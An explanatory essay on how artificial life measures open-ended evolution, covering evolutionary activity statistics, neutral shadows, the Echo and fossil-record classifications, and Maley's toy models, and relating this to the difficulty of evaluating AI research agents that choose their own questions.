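# Measuring open-endedness: artificial life's tests and the evaluation of self-directed research agents

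## Open-endedness and research agents that choose their own questions

Open-endedness is the capacity of a system to keep producing new and significant things without settling into repetition or a final state. The concept comes from artificial life, a field that studies life-like processes by building them. Most of this work simulates evolving populations in software, though *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) also counts robots and laboratory chemistry as part of the field. Since the early 1990s, artificial life researchers have looked for a test that can distinguish a system that will keep producing new things from one that is about to stop. Evaluators of AI research agents have recently run into a similar difficulty. They can grade an agent on an assigned problem by checking its answer, but when the agent chooses its own problem, they have nothing prepared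 to check its work against.

### Evolution on Earth and its imitations

The standard example of an open-ended system is life itself. Evolution has run on Earth for about four billion years, and Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of around a trillion species of microbes alone. Most scientists think the process is unfinished because, as far as anyone knows, the mechanisms that produced this variety still work as they always have. It need not be strictly endless, since the planet is finite. But *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that, in practice, we should expect more novelty on geological timescales, because there are so many possible genotypes and body forms and evolution is so far from equilibrium.

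A computer memory full of short programs that only copy themselves illustrates most of the vocabulary. Copying sometimes introduces errors, and most errors break the program. One error shortens the copying routine, so the program that carries it finishes sooner and leaves more copies than its neighbours. Eventually all the programs carry the shorter routine. The routine is a component, meaning the unit whose appearance and persistence a researcher tracks. It spread through selection, in which some variants leave more copies than others because of what they do. It is also an adaptation, because it spread by copying faster and not by luck.

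The researcher could have tracked a different component. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) lists genes, whole organisms and species as possibilities. The choice matters a good deal because someone who tracks entire programs will record a new component every time a harmless mutation appears, while someone who tracks copying routines will record almost none.

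The example is close to a real system, Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Tierra's self-copying programs evolved with no explicit score to maximise, and for a time they produced real novelties. But according to Taylor, Bedau and colleagues in *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), the report of a workshop in York, every run eventually reached a point after which the only new changes were neutral ones, which make no difference to survival.

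Researchers disagree about why simulations stall. One explanation is that they run out of possibilities. A designer usually defines a very large set of things that could exist and starts the population in a small part of it, so the run looks open-ended until the population has used up the set. Another explanation is that the environment isn't rich enough. Steen Rasmussen, who works on protocells (minimal self-reproducing assemblies of molecules), told the York workshop that simulated evolution of the protocell design only optimised its metabolic rate. Rasmussen thought a richer environment would help, but that complexity added without principle was likely to yield only "black tar".

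Some participants at York doubted that there was anything to explain. They thought the sensible starting assumption was that these simulations are unbounded and only need more time and bigger worlds. Others held that the simulations lack some enabling condition, which more computer time would not supply. The disagreement is hard to settle by experiment because a longer run can refute the claim that a given system has stopped for good, but can't show that the system will not stop later. Packard and colleagues said in 2019 that no artificial-life model came near the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that nobody understood the mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

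### The hallmarks

Researchers have proposed many definitions of open-ended evolution, and they do not all cover the same systems. Soros and colleagues collect several. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry required that the number of possible types far exceed the number of individuals in any realistic population. Tim Taylor required that components keep evolving new forms rather than stop at some optimum. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues required that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. A system could meet Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's condition without ever changing, because it concerns only which types are possible. At York, Alastair Channon objected to including complexity in the definition at all, arguing that researchers could then no longer ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow.

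Novelty alone is too easy to produce to be a useful measure of open-endedness. Channon gives the example of a population of strings of ones and zeros in a world that favours longer strings. New adaptive traits would keep evolving for as long as the computer ran, but they would interest nobody. Arend Hintze built a deliberately simple model that generates new entities without end, each different from the last but all statistically similar. This is why the definition above requires things to be significant as well as new, and most of the difficulty in measuring open-endedness comes from the requirement of significance.

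Workshop participants made progress by setting definitions aside and asking what an open-ended system looks like from outside. At the York meeting in July 2015, they distinguished hallmarks, which are observable behaviours such as a continuing stream of new adaptations, from mechanisms, which are proposed causes of those behaviours, such as a large enough population. They also concluded that there is more than one kind of open-endedness, and that a single system can show several. They preferred the word "ongoing" to "perpetual" because open-ended evolution continues without lasting forever. No one can establish in a finite time that a quantity is unbounded, but a researcher can report that it rose without levelling off up to a certain time, then fit bounded and unbounded curves to the data and see which fits better.

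York's list had two main branches: ongoing adaptive novelty, which covered new adaptations, new kinds of entities, major transitions and the evolution of evolvability, and ongoing growth of complexity, which covered the entities and their interactions. The branches overlapped, because a new kind of entity may exist because of a new adaptation and may also be more complex, so one event can fall under three headings. After another workshop in Tokyo in 2018, Packard and colleagues replaced the branches with a flat list of four types, and Channon explains how the older headings map onto them.

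| Tokyo type: ongoing generation of | York hallmarks it takes in |
|---|---|
| 1. Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions | New adaptations; new kinds of entities; growing complexity of entities; growing complexity of interactions |
| 2. Evolution of evolvability | Evolution of evolvability |
| 3. Major transitions | Major transitions |
| 4. Semantic evolution | None |

Most simulations are meant to produce interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, but Packard and colleagues concede that the word "interesting" makes this type of open-endedness vague and subjective. Later work has defined the word statistically. In a study of patents, Mark Bedau and colleagues ran a learning algorithm on the stream of filings and counted a new cluster of technology as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. Channon uses evolutionary activity, a running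 count of how long a component has existed and been in use, and counts an entity as interesting if it contains a new component that has lasted longer than chance would explain. Both methods replace a judgement with a number, but they exclude anything that is interesting for another reason. Channon acknowledges this for novelties that bring no adaptive advantage.

Evolution of evolvability means that a population's capacity to adapt changes. In most simulations, the programmer fixes how mutation and recombination work. If the organisms' genomes encode those operations, evolution can alter them, and later generations may evolve improvements that earlier ones could not have.

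In a major transition, entities that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger whole, and from then on only the whole reproduces. For example, individual cells joined to form multicellular organisms. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, who introduced the term, thought the transitions in life's history could easily not have happened and that there might be no more of them. Transitions also face a physical limit. David Ackley pointed out at York that each one yields larger and slower individuals, so a finite world would end up with a single individual that lives forever. Ackley proposed requiring indefinite scalability, which means that whenever a system hits a ceiling, adding space, matter or memory should raise it.

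Semantic evolution, the new type, is change in what things mean. Takashi Ikegami and colleagues found it on a photo-sharing site, where the meanings of tags shifted as users kept combining old tags into new ones. The keywords that characterise clusters of patents shift in a similar way. Both examples come from human activity, and Packard and colleagues acknowledge that semantic evolution may turn out to be a special case of type 1.

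They presented the four types as provisional because they had not agreed on the best scheme. The general approach has still held up. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report significant consensus on the hallmarks and less on the mechanisms behind them. Despite the agreement on hallmarks, Soros and colleagues find no accepted gold-standard measure of open-endedness.

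### Three degrees of self-direction

Nothing on the Tokyo list requires genes, and Packard and colleagues extend open-endedness to processes that are neither biological nor Darwinian. The work on patents treats technology as one of these processes. Scientific research is another obvious candidate, since its answers keep leading to questions that nobody could have asked before. Whether an AI system doing research could be open-ended in this sense depends first on how much of the research it directs.

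A research agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with tools for writing code and running experiments, that carries out part of a research project. It may improve a metric or answer a question that a person has given it, or it may choose the question itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes AI use inside the company, compares a similar progression to an engineer's career. A beginner repairs a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network slows under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

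Agents have already outperformed skilled people at improving a given metric in at least some tests. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

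The best-documented case of agents answering a question they were given is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic set a floor, the weak supervisor's performance on its own, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the distance between them in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Because the rubric gave the agents a number to increase, the case is closer to improving a metric than most research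 questions would be.

There is much less evidence about how well agents choose the question. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Its closest measurement comes from 129 working sessions in which a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The trend is informative, but the 64% isn't a fair comparison with human judgement, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the human choice left room for improvement. The test also doesn't measure choosing the question, because a person had already decided what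 to investigate in every session.

Anthropic also reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, with a Claude model again as the judge. Here "open-ended" means that a task has no clear specification, even if a person chose the problem. One such task was to find out why a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, a problem an engineer had noticed and wanted fixed.

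OpenAI's figures suggest the same. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by phase of research, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI that begins with "Decide", and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence on its own, since a decision about what to study may take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. But it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

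The newest figures come from OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main results: agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, with a 79% success rate at checking training runs and a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference (running finished models). Because researchers chose and assigned the tasks, an agent could score 100% without picking a question, or choose excellent questions and still score badly because it writes poor code. OpenAI said in November that humans remain central to AI development.

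Published evidence suggests that current AI systems are very good at improving a given metric and capable, though uneven, at answering a given question, but people still choose most of the metrics and questions. How long this will last is uncertain. Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement, but notes that AI systems have acquired other qualitative skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. Some evaluators already let agents pick their own topics and ask experts to grade the results.

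Evaluators of self-directed research agents face the same problem as the builders of artificial worlds, who can gather statistics only on the kinds of entities they specified beforehand and so have no ready way to recognise a new kind. Scoring requires a target fixed in advance, but people value open-ended systems for going beyond such targets.

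## Echo and the fossil record: the first statistical test for unbounded evolution

The philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed measuring evolution by keeping a running count called evolutionary activity. Researchers who use this method don't have to decide what a system ought to produce.

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, asked what separates evolution from other kinds of change, and concluded that an innovation matters if it persists and organisms keep using it. Constant change isn't enough, since a turbulent fluid changes constantly without evolving. Inheritance isn't enough either, because DNA that does nothing can accumulate in a population for generations. Counting new genes would therefore mislead, since many are useless, and so would counting the genes that persist, since an unused gene may persist only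 because nothing removes it.

Bedau and Packard tried this on simulated bugs that search for food on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. Each bug carries a table of 1,024 entries, one for every pattern of food it could sense around it, and each entry prescribes a move. They attached a counter to every entry. The counter rose by one whenever the bug used the entry, passed to offspring with the entry, and returned to zero if the entry mutated. Moving uses up food. If bugs keep using an entry over many generations, it must on average bring in more food than it uses up, or its carriers would have died out.

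On a plot of these counts against time, an entry that catches on appears as a rising line, which Bedau and Packard called an activity wave. As long as new waves keep starting, the population is absorbing useful innovations. They thought the method would also work outside biology. One could give every theorem a counter that rises when someone uses it to prove another, or treat citations as the usage of a scientific article. They noted that a population of articles is odd because no member ever dies.

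### Diversity, total activity and new activity

In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) wanted to compare a simulation with the fossil record. Because no one can count how often an extinct animal used a gene, they replaced usage with age, so that a component's counter rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. They reasoned that, other things being equal, a component that stays well adapted will last longer. This made the measure far easier to apply, but an unused component now accumulates activity as fast as one in frequent use. Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, later restored some of the link to usage by counting a component as existing only while it is in use.

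The activity of component i at time t, written aᵢ(t), is the number of steps up to t in which the component has existed. It drops to zero if the component dies out. Channon, in *Passing the ALife test*, states this last condition explicitly. The 1998 formula omits it, although the other definitions don't work without it. Four statistics follow from the counters:

- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0.
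- Total activity, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), is the sum of the activities of all components.
- Mean activity is A(t) / D(t).
- New activity is (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), where the sum includes only components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁.

The two limits in the last definition set a range of ages. A component younger than a₀ may have survived by luck, and one older than a₁ is no longer new. New activity therefore comes from components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

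Suppose component X exists at steps 1 to 4, Y at steps 2 and 3, and Z at step 4 only. Suppose also that chance can explain an age of 1 but not 2, and that the band contains only age 2.

| Step | X | Y | Z | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
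| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

At step 4, diversity is 2, total activity is 4 + 1 = 5 and mean activity is 2.5. Y is extinct, so it contributes nothing. Without the extinction rule, Y would keep its activity of 2 forever, and step 4 would have three components and a total of 7. Steps 3 and 4 have the same diversity, total and mean, even though Z has replaced Y. Only new activity differs, because Y has just reached the band at step 3, while at step 4 X is too old for it and Z is too young.

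Bedau (1999), in *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution*, describes this as the difference between extent and intensity. Total and mean activity measure how much adaptive structure a system has built up, and new activity measures how fast it is adding more. Extent may keep growing while intensity falls to zero if a set of well-adapted components survives indefinitely and no new adaptations arise. If evolution keeps producing adaptations but soon destroys them, intensity is positive and extent stays low.

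Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, noticed that the 1998 paper defines new activity twice, once as a sum and once as an integral, and that the two disagree. The sum adds up the ages of the components in the band, while the integral only counts the components. At step 3 of the example, the sum gives 1 and the integral gives one half. Some researchers have since used the sum and others the integral. The choice can't change how a system is classified, because the classification depends only on whether new activity is above zero, but published values are comparable only if they use the same version.

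### A copy of the system without selection

Genotypes (complete sets of genes) accumulate age even when none is better than any other, since some will last longer by chance. To find out how much activity chance alone would produce, Bedau and colleagues built a neutral shadow, a copy of the system that has the same births, deaths and mutation rate but selects survivors at random.

Echo was an artificial ecology designed by the computer scientist John Holland. Each run of Echo had its own shadow, a copy that had no effect on the run itself. The shadow's creatures had no location, ate nothing and never met. Whenever a creature was born in Echo, the program picked a shadow creature at random, with equal probability, to be a parent. The child inherited the parent's genotype unless a mutation gave it a new and unique one. Whenever a creature died in Echo, the program killed a random shadow creature.

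Bedau and colleagues used the shadow to set the threshold for new activity. They pooled all the activity values from each system over a whole run and plotted how common each value was. Low values were relatively more common in the shadow and high values in Echo, as one would expect if natural selection removes poor genotypes early and preserves good ones. In one run of five million steps, the two curves crossed at an activity of 210,000. Bedau and colleagues then drew a band around the crossing point, extending it on each side by 5% of the distance from that point to the highest activity in either system. The band ran from 170,000 to 250,000, which implies that the longest-lived genotype survived for about a million steps.

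The crossing point is a weak threshold for any single genotype. A genotype of exactly that age is equally likely to have come from Echo or from the shadow, so its age is no evidence of adaptation. The band also includes ages just below the crossing point, which are more typical of the shadow. But Bedau and colleagues also subtracted the shadow's new activity and mean activity from Echo's and treated only a clear surplus as adaptive.

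A population can show much more activity than its shadow without adapting, as Miconi showed with two small simulations. Each had a population of 100, and each generation replaced ten members with mutated copies of survivors. In one simulation, Miconi made half the population five times as likely as the rest to be picked to survive and reproduce, but chose that half at random and kept changing its members. In the other, every newborn received a random fitness unrelated to its genes. Neither population could adapt, because no advantage passed from parent to child. Yet both had much higher activity than their shadows, and their longest-lived genotypes lasted about ten times as long as the shadows'.

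The shadow removes every difference in survival between individuals, heritable or not. A gap between a system and its shadow therefore shows that some individuals did better than others, but the cause need not be genetic. In a simple simulation, a researcher who knows the rules can usually rule out other causes. Miconi was concerned with complicated systems such as Echo, where nobody can be certain of this just from reading the rules. Channon separately worried that a shadow gradually drifts away from the run it is meant to copy. To address this, Channon proposed resetting the shadow at intervals, and later proposed normalising each component's activity separately.

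### Three classes of evolution

Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term evolution into three classes based on how three of the statistics behaved, after subtracting the shadow's activity if there was one.

| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2 | Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

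Mean activity is bounded in class 3. Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so it grows without limit if the number of components does, even when the average component gets no older. It would also grow without limit if diversity stayed level and mean activity kept rising, a possibility that Bedau and colleagues mention in a footnote but had never observed.

The three classes don't cover every logical possibility. Standish reports in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that Bedau added another when presenting the work, for systems that have no new activity but whose existing components keep ageing indefinitely. Standish calls such systems unbounded but uncreative. The addition moves the biosphere from class 3 to class 4, so class numbers in later papers may not match the original ones.

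The appendix to the 1998 paper defines a statistic f as unbounded if sup f(t) / t, the highest value f has reached divided by the time elapsed, tends to a number above zero as t goes to infinity. It defines f as positive if the average of f over time tends to a number above zero. This definition of "unbounded" is stricter than the everyday one. A diversity that grew with the square root of time would eventually pass any fixed limit, but the definition counts it as bounded because its ratio to t shrinks towards zero.

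The ratio at the end of a finite run can mislead. If a population holds steady at 20 genotypes for five million steps, the final ratio is 0.000004, which is above zero even though diversity isn't growing. Researchers therefore have to judge where the ratio is heading from the shape of the curve so far. When Standish spread his own simulated ecology, Ecolab, over separate cells, diversity rose for a while and then settled at a higher level than in the version without space. A record that ended during the rise would have looked like class 3.

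### Echo's results

Echo was a good candidate for the test because Holland had built it to show natural selection producing complex structures. An Echo world consists of one or more sites, each with a supply of resources represented as letters. An agent has a chromosome made of the same letters and a store of spare ones. The chromosome includes tags, which other agents can detect, and conditions, which they can't. When two agents meet, the program compares the tags of one with the conditions of the other to decide whether they fight, trade or mate. Agents give up resources as a metabolic tax to stay alive, and they reproduce when they have collected enough letters to copy their chromosomes. Holland specified no external score, so an agent's success depends on its surroundings and on the other agents.

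Bedau and colleagues ran Echo in single-site worlds and varied three settings across the whole range in which populations survive: the mutation rate, the probability that agents interact, and the metabolic tax. Echo's behavior always fell in class 1 or 2.

With mutation at or near zero, only one genotype exists at a time, and its age rises by one with every step. Raw mean activity therefore rises linearly throughout the run, which looks like unbounded growth. The shadow's mean activity rises at the same rate, so subtracting it leaves zero, and the run belongs in class 1. With mutation near its maximum, almost every child differs from its parent, so a good genotype cannot spread and Echo again behaves like its shadow. Class 1 also appears at moderate mutation rates if agents rarely interact and the tax is low, as in one run with an interaction probability of 0.05 and a tax of 0.01.

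Class 2 appears when mutation rates lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, interaction probabilities between 0.5 and 1, and taxes between 0.15 and 0.4. The run with the crossing point at 210,000 was in Class 2. Its new activity and mean activity were both well above the shadow's, so selection was preserving some genotypes for longer than chance would. Its diversity stayed bounded and was lower than the shadow's because a successful genotype crowds out others.

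Echo's bounded diversity should not count heavily against it. Resources arrived at a fixed rate at a single site, and agents used up resources to stay alive, so the world could support only a limited number of them. A population cannot contain more genotypes than agents, so Echo could not meet the diversity condition for class 3, whatever evolved in it. The alternative condition, ever-rising mean activity, would have required its genotypes to last longer and longer on average. Bedau and colleagues took Echo's result as evidence that it lacks whatever drives the growth of adaptive activity in the biosphere, but at least part of what it lacks is room for a larger population.

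### The fossil result

For the biosphere, Bedau and colleagues used two catalogues that record when taxonomic families (groups of related genera) first and last appear as fossils. Michael Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. They would have preferred to track species, but the data on families are much more complete. They began with the Cambrian period because earlier fossils are scarce.

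Both catalogues fell into class 3. Mass extinctions caused dips in the curves, but over the whole period the number of families rose, new families kept appearing, and their mean activity stayed bounded. This agreed with an earlier paper by most of the same team, *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998), which had found that cumulative activity increased in the biosphere but not in two artificial systems.

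Bedau and colleagues had no shadow for the fossil data and argued that they didn't need one. A badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving any trace, so a family's presence in the record is good evidence that it was well adapted. They therefore placed the band for new activity at the bottom of the scale, where every newly recorded family counts. This was a looser standard than the one for Echo, where a genotype had to outlast its random counterparts to count as adaptive.

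The argument is plausible for families that were seriously defective, but it doesn't separate well-adapted families from lucky ones. Some genotypes in Echo's shadow lasted 170,000 steps or more by luck alone. This problem matters most if the living world was expanding. A population spreading into new territory could split into more and more families by chance, and its diversity would rise without any adaptation. In a simulation, comparing the run with its shadow would reveal this, because new and mean activity would be no higher in the real run than in the random one, and the system would drop to class 1. The fossil analysis had no equivalent check. But this difference doesn't explain why Echo did worse, since Echo's diversity would have been bounded with or without a shadow.

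Without a shadow model, the fossil result depends almost entirely on the curve showing the number of known families over time. New activity is positive as long as new families keep appearing, and mean activity is bounded. The biosphere falls in class 3 instead of class 2 because the number of known families rises and seems not to level off.

Palaeontologists have good reasons to distrust that kind of curve. Recent rocks have yielded far more fossils than ancient ones, a bias known as the "pull of the present", so a count of known families would tend to rise towards the present even if the true number had been constant. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this and left it for future work. *Biotic and environmental dynamics through the Late Jurassic–Early Cretaceous transition* explains that early studies of diversity, including Sepkoski's, typically used raw counts, which are risky to read literally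 because sampling is uneven. Sampling varies between places as well as periods. Vilhena and Smith (2013), in *Spatial Bias in the Marine Fossil Record*, analysed 481,613 marine fossils and found that the location of the sites and the intensity of collecting almost completely determined where diversity appeared to be high.

The most direct challenge comes from land vertebrates. *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact*, a study of 60,859 fossil occurrences, found that the area from which the fossils come expands exponentially over time, and that changes in this area explain up to 67% of the change in the number of known species. When the study compared regions of roughly equal size, diversity was constrained for tens to hundreds of millions of years. It rose two- to three-fold after the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, 66 million years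 ago, and then stopped rising.

These results are regional, and the global total could still have grown if the regions came to differ more from one another. Standish had already suggested that this could happen when continents separate. If one supercontinent breaks into six equal continents with almost no migration between them, each evolves its own species. Ecologists find that the number of species in an area grows roughly as a power of its size, and Standish took the power to be 0.3. Each continent then holds 6⁻⁰·³ times as many species as the supercontinent did, and all six together hold 6 × 6⁻⁰·³ = 6⁰·⁷, or about 3.5 times as many. Standish called this a rough estimate, but thought the effect would account for a significant fraction of the growth since the Permian. The extra species would be real and would have evolved in the ordinary way, but the growth would come from the movement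 of continents and would end when they stopped separating.

*Unravelling the drivers of marine biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* presents a recent simulation in which global marine diversity levels off at the end of the Cretaceous. The index that the paper derives from fossils, however, keeps rising. According to the paper, the mismatch may come from limitations of the model, from poorer preservation and sampling of older fossils, or from both. *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots* describes a wider, decades-long dispute between scientists who think the Earth can hold only so many species and others who think life is so far below any such limit that the limit can be ignored.

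So the fossil result is less secure than it looked in 1998. Nobody in this dispute doubts that evolution kept producing new kinds of organisms, but the classification also requires the number of kinds alive at once to keep growing. If global diversity has a ceiling, the biosphere belongs in class 2 with Echo's more active runs, and the three classes no longer distinguish the standard example of open-ended evolution from a single-site simulation. A world where quite different species kept replacing the old ones for ever, but the number of species stayed constant, would also be in class 2 unless its species lasted longer and longer. Growth in diversity is therefore a doubtful stand-in for open-endedness, even where researchers can measure it well.

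### Choosing the components in advance

Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that their statistics directly count only the kinds of components that the researcher specified beforehand, and called this the "emergence" problem. They thought the problem did not arise for fossils, because biologists had identified the relevant groups in retrospect. They also thought the designers of existing simulations usually understood their systems well enough to choose sensibly which components to count.

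Bedau and colleagues also replied that an important innovation at one level should leave traces at others. When multicellular life began, the new organisms brought many new cell types with them. Statistics on individual cell types would therefore have shown a burst of activity, even if the observer had no category for a multicellular organism. Bedau and colleagues saw no such trace in Echo and concluded that higher-level innovation was probably not happening there.

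This reply works when the new entity changes its components, but not when it is only a new arrangement of old parts. Bedau and Packard had already described such a case in 1992. If certain combinations of genes are useful in ways that the separate genes are not, sexual reproduction could spread a valuable new combination through a population while each gene remained as common as before. Counters on single genes would register nothing, even though the population had evolved considerably. The missing signature in Echo is therefore only moderate evidence. If agents with familiar genotypes had settled into a new pattern of trade, a count of genotypes might not have shown it.

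The opposite error is to count harmless mutations as new components. Bedau and Packard's example was the DNA between protein-coding segments, which they assumed has no adaptive value. If this DNA changed quickly, counting every letter could show high activity in a population that wasn't adapting. They advised counting only units that selection can act on, and expected results at different levels to agree at least roughly. By 1998, Bedau and colleagues accepted that one system might fall into different classes at different levels, so a classification depends on both the system and the choice of components. Later critics argued that no measure fixed in advance can track an open-ended system.

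Bedau and colleagues still regarded the three classes as a feasible and objective test. They suspected that no existing artificial system would reach class 3, and they ranked building one that would among the highest priorities of artificial life.

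## Toy models built to pass the test

Bedau and colleagues had challenged the field to build an artificial system that reached class 3. Within about a year, Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) presented four very simple models, called Urmodels, and concluded that the last two met the challenge. This result was awkward because the models were too uninteresting for anyone to mistake them for living nature.

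When a dull system passes a test of open-endedness, the test may have either of two faults. Its statistics may show adaptation where there is none, or they may correctly measure something less than people wanted from open-ended evolution. A better control, such as an improved neutral shadow, can fix only the first fault.

### Four models on a grid

Maley began by relaxing the test to require that diversity keep rising only while the system still had room for more. Every evolving system has a limit on its diversity. On Earth, for example, life is limited at least by the finite number of molecules. But most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth goes unused, so Maley thought life was still far below its limit. On this view, the fossil record shows only a growth phase, and it would be unfair to expect a simulation to keep growing after it has filled its world.

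All four Urmodels use a grid of 256 by 256 squares. Each square is a niche that can hold a species, and each species has a 32-bit genotype. The genotypes are the components. Maley stopped the runs before the grid filled, averaged 50 runs of each model, and compared them with neutral shadows.

Urmodel 1 is random spread. A single species starts in the centre, and every occupied square copies its species into any empty square next to it, flipping one bit each time. The occupied area forms a diamond of about 2t² squares after t steps, so it takes about 128 steps to fill half the grid. Diversity rises throughout, but only because the occupied area is growing. Genotype has no effect on reproduction, and the ages of the components match the shadow's exactly.

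Urmodel 2 adds selection by rewarding dissimilarity. Neighbouring species compete for both empty and occupied squares, and the species whose genotype differs from its competitors' in the most bits wins, on the assumption that a species is safer if it shares few resources with its neighbours. Only one copy in ten now mutates. Diversity and mean activity rose without levelling off, but new activity declined slowly, apparently towards zero, so this model failed too.

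In Urmodel 3, the evolving species are parasites, and every square contains a host with its own fixed pattern of 32 bits. A parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match the host's, and the first parasite matches none. A new parasite can displace a neighbour if it would be at least as fit in that square. Attempts to invade a host that has never been infected succeed only one time in ten, which slows the spread. Over about 1,400 steps, diversity and mean activity kept rising, and new activity stayed above zero.

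In Urmodel 4, the hosts also evolve. A host does better when a parasite matches fewer of its bits, and only hosts can expand into empty squares. When a defence spreads through the hosts, parasites that can match it gain an advantage, and the defence soon stops working. Diversity again kept rising, and new activity was positive, but mean activity levelled off because genotypes replaced one another so quickly.

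| Urmodel | What drives it | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random spread | Rising | Same as shadow | Same as shadow |
| 2 | Reward for dissimilarity | Rising | Falling towards zero | Rising |
| 3 | Parasites matching fixed hosts | Rising | Positive, but below shadow | Rising |
| 4 | Parasites and hosts both evolving | Rising | Positive and above shadow | Level, and below shadow |

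Maley counted Urmodels 3 and 4 as passes. Urmodel 4 shows the same pattern as the fossil record. Urmodel 3 differs only in its rising mean activity, which Maley thought might level off if parasites could also die of causes other than competition. Maley still wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system, and suspected that many existing simulations would pass if researchers looked only at their growth phase and delayed the limit on growth for long enough.

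### Maley's two lessons

The first lesson was that a measure based on persistence can miss real adaptation. In Urmodel 4, a successful genotype creates the pressure that eliminates it, so the better it does, the sooner it may disappear. Even in an unchanging environment, if selection is strong, an improvement may spread through a population and be replaced by the next so quickly that the winners have shorter lives than genotypes that survive by chance.

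Maley proposed looking for rapid growth instead. The revised new activity statistic would count components that have more than p₀ copies while younger than k₀ steps, with both thresholds taken from the shadow. It would include a gene that spreads to half the population in a few generations and then vanishes, although such a gene would never reach the age that the original statistic requires.

The second lesson was that the statistics leave out much of what makes life impressive. The niches in the Urmodels are squares that Maley laid out beforehand, and in most cases any genotype can survive if it lands on an empty one. Living things create niches for one another, as a tree does for the insects in its bark, so Maley wanted an open-ended system to generate its own. The Urmodels also never produce anything surprising. Maley remarked that a puddle of varied algae might be very diverse, but a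 rain forest is more inspiring because it is complex. Maley hoped for a measure of complexity that was easy to compute, and would have used it to require that the most complex organisms keep becoming more complex, in addition to requiring unbounded diversity.

According to the first lesson, the test is too strict on systems with fast turnover, and according to the second, it is too lenient on systems that are merely diverse. Because these errors are opposite, changing the thresholds could not correct both.

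### Channon's rebuttal

Channon rejected both passes because Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley had observed both models only during their initial growth.

Maley acknowledged that Urmodel 3's new activity stayed below its shadow's, but the model's was rising while the shadow's was falling, and Maley saw no reason why the curves should not eventually cross. Channon saw no reason to think that they would. Channon has the better case, because Bedau and colleagues treated only a surplus over the shadow as adaptive, and Urmodel 3 never showed one. It passed only on the forecast that the curves would cross, which a larger grid and a longer run could have checked. Under the original rules it should have failed, so it is not an example of a toy model that passes the test.

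The objection to Urmodel 4 is less decisive. Its average genotype survived for less time than it would have under random selection, which normally suggests that selection is preserving nothing. But Maley's first lesson also predicts this for an arms race between hosts and parasites. New activity was higher than in the shadow, so selection probably did preserve some genotypes for longer than chance would have.

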